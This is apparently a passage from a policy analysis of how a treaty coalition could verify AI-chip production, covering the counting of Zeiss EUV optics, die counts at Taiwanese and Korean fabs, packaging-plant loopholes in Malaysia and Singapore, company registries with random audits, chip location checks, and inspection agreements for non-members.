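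**Chips made without EUV** do not appear in the count. Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines, but they can make accelerators with immersion DUV machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, twice the number of EUV machines it plans for 2026. Inspectors could also count Zeiss's lenses for immersion machines, but they would miss Nikon's machines and any Chinese ones built with salvaged lenses.

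Even a perfect count of EUV machines would be a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Suppose a machine runs for 80 percent of the year and exposes one layer on each of 150 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 25 EUV layers and holds 60 large processors, half of which work, the machine could print about 1.3 million working processors a year. But fabs also use EUV for phone chips and memory, so the number of AI chips depends on what they choose to make.

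Counting optics is therefore most useful for limiting how fast chipmaking capacity can grow and for detecting a secret fab. A discrepancy in the count would be especially suspicious in the next few years. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML does not expect to meet demand in those years, so the company has no commercial reason to leave optics unused.

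Inspectors could do the counting without entering Zeiss's workshops. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of certain missile plants. They could weigh large vehicles leaving the plants and, in some cases, X-ray them. This method would suit EUV optics because they are heavy. According to Tom's Hardware, the High-NA projection optics weigh 12 tons, roughly seven times as much as the standard ones, so even the standard ones weigh about 1.7 tons.

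The coalition could also count the sets when they arrive at ASML in the Netherlands. It would then need German cooperation only to check that Zeiss had not sent any elsewhere. German export licence records would help, but they would not include a shipment Zeiss had hidden from the licensing office.

### Would inspecting Taiwan and South Korea be enough?

The case for leaving Malaysia and Singapore out of the inspections has three premises:

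1. Every leading accelerator needs a processor die and several HBM stacks.
2. Inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea can count nearly all the processor and memory dies as they leave the fabs.
3. Packaging and testing cannot create more dies. They can only use or waste them.

The count of dies at the fabs therefore sets an upper limit on the number of accelerators, wherever they are packaged. Micron and Intel also make dies outside Taiwan and South Korea, and China has its own fabs. But the main fabs outside Taiwan and South Korea are also in leading-six states, so the coalition could extend the count to them without inspecting packaging plants.

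The usual reply is that packaging can move to a non-member. An upper limit shows how many accelerators could exist, but not where they are. A packaging plant could report good dies as faulty and sell them secretly. Because it handles both the processor and the memory, it could claim to have lost them in one failed package.

A plant that tests processors can hide some of them by underreporting how many work. A fab knows how many dies are on a wafer, but not how many work until someone tests them, and Intel's Penang complex will sort dies as well as package them. Suppose a fab sends such a plant 10,000 wafers with 60 processors on each. If 70 percent work but the plant reports 65 percent, 30,000 working processors are missing from the records. If each is as powerful as an H100, they would fill 1,875 clusters of 16, the largest cluster size the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites.

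The treaty's rule that broken chips count as working ones would largely close this gap. The plant could not write off a faulty die or failed package without presenting it. If Malaysia refused to admit inspectors, the coalition could require the plant to send its scrap back to Taiwan or the United States for counting. This would add shipping costs and delay, but Malaysia would only have to let the scrap leave.

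The coalition could also prevent packaging from moving to a non-member. The treaty's presumption against sending AI chips to non-members also covers packaging machines and probably bare processor dies, so TSMC could not send a die to Penang without permission unless Malaysia had joined. If the coalition refused permission, it would lose packaging capacity, including part of Micron's HBM output once the Singapore plant is running.

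That answer works only if the coalition controls the fabs. A coalition without China could not stop a Chinese chipmaker from sending its dies to Malaysia, where a Chinese company already owns a large packaging plant. The coalition would then need Malaysian inspectors, or at least Malaysian customs records, to learn how many accelerators the plant had packaged.

Inspecting only the fabs is enough to limit the total number of AI chips if the coalition includes every country that makes advanced dies, but it does not show where the chips went.

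### Company records

Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of the six is based in a second-tier state, so those states' governments would not have to join.

The six companies see a large part of the market, but the list leaves out AMD, the memory makers, the server assemblers and smaller cloud companies. In the Epoch AI data that *How to Catch a GPU* cites, about 3.4 million AI chips belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners, and another 1.1 million were in China. Nvidia may know which company bought a server without knowing where the buyer sent it, as the fraud case in Singapore suggests.

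Belfield would check the records with random audits, arguing that anyone who wants to train a frontier model needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal the theft. If a fraction d of the registered chips is missing, and auditors try to find n of them at random, the chance that they discover at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − d)<sup>n</sup>

If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, auditors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of discovering that some are gone. If only 16 are missing, they would need to check more than 170,000 for the same chance. Random audits therefore suit Belfield's aim of preventing large training runs, but they can't enforce a limit as low as the one in the draft treaty.

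Private contracts could also let auditors check plants in Malaysia or Singapore. Nvidia could require its packaging contractors to admit an accounting firm, and Intel and Micron, which own their plants there, could invite auditors themselves. The host government would not have to sign anything, though it could forbid the visits.

Companies' own records might satisfy a group of American allies. They would be much less likely to satisfy China and the United States in a joint agreement, because each would suspect the other's companies of helping their government cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. A company's records would be weak evidence that such a state was complying.

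Chips that report their location could replace some of the paperwork. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip is at most 200 kilometres away if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less. That could show a chip was not in China, but not whether it was in Singapore or in one of the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

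A chip also cannot respond until it is installed and switched on, so the method would not track dies through a packaging plant. Current chips may also not be secure enough to stop a government from faking the response. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected secure versions to take another two to five years. One proposed design adds a small security processor to a finished chip inside a tamper-proof case. If packaging or server plants did that work, inspectors would have even more reason to visit them.

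### Inspection agreements without membership

A state can accept inspectors without joining a treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues base their proposal for Taiwan's chip plants on this arrangement.

Singapore could sign an agreement of this kind for Micron's HBM plant, and Malaysia for Intel's complex in Penang. Inspectors would need the right to enter the plants, see production and scrap records, and compare them with customs data. They would also need to arrive quickly. The draft treaty requires a member to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council approving the visit, and normally limits such visits to 20 a year for each member. An agreement with Malaysia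 could copy those terms.

The coalition would also have to exempt the packaging plants from the treaty's presumption against sending chips to non-members, because otherwise they would have no dies to package. The exemption could cover only chips that leave the country again, so Malaysia and Singapore would still be denied chips for new data centres. But a government that admitted inspectors would probably want data centre chips in return. If it got them, it would have most of the duties and benefits of membership without a vote.

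An agreement limited to a few plants would also give the coalition less protection if the host country changed its mind. A member leaving the draft treaty has to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Malaysia might agree to a notice period for inspections, but it probably wouldn't promise to give up Intel's machines. The coalition's main protection would be its ability to stop sending dies to Penang.

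For Germany, a narrower agreement covering only the gates of the two Zeiss sites could be enough. This approach would be harder in Israel if the coalition restricted chip design, because inspectors would have to question engineers and read confidential files. The American companies that own the files might resist as strongly as the Israeli government. The coalition would need an agreement with the UK about data centres, but not about chip production.
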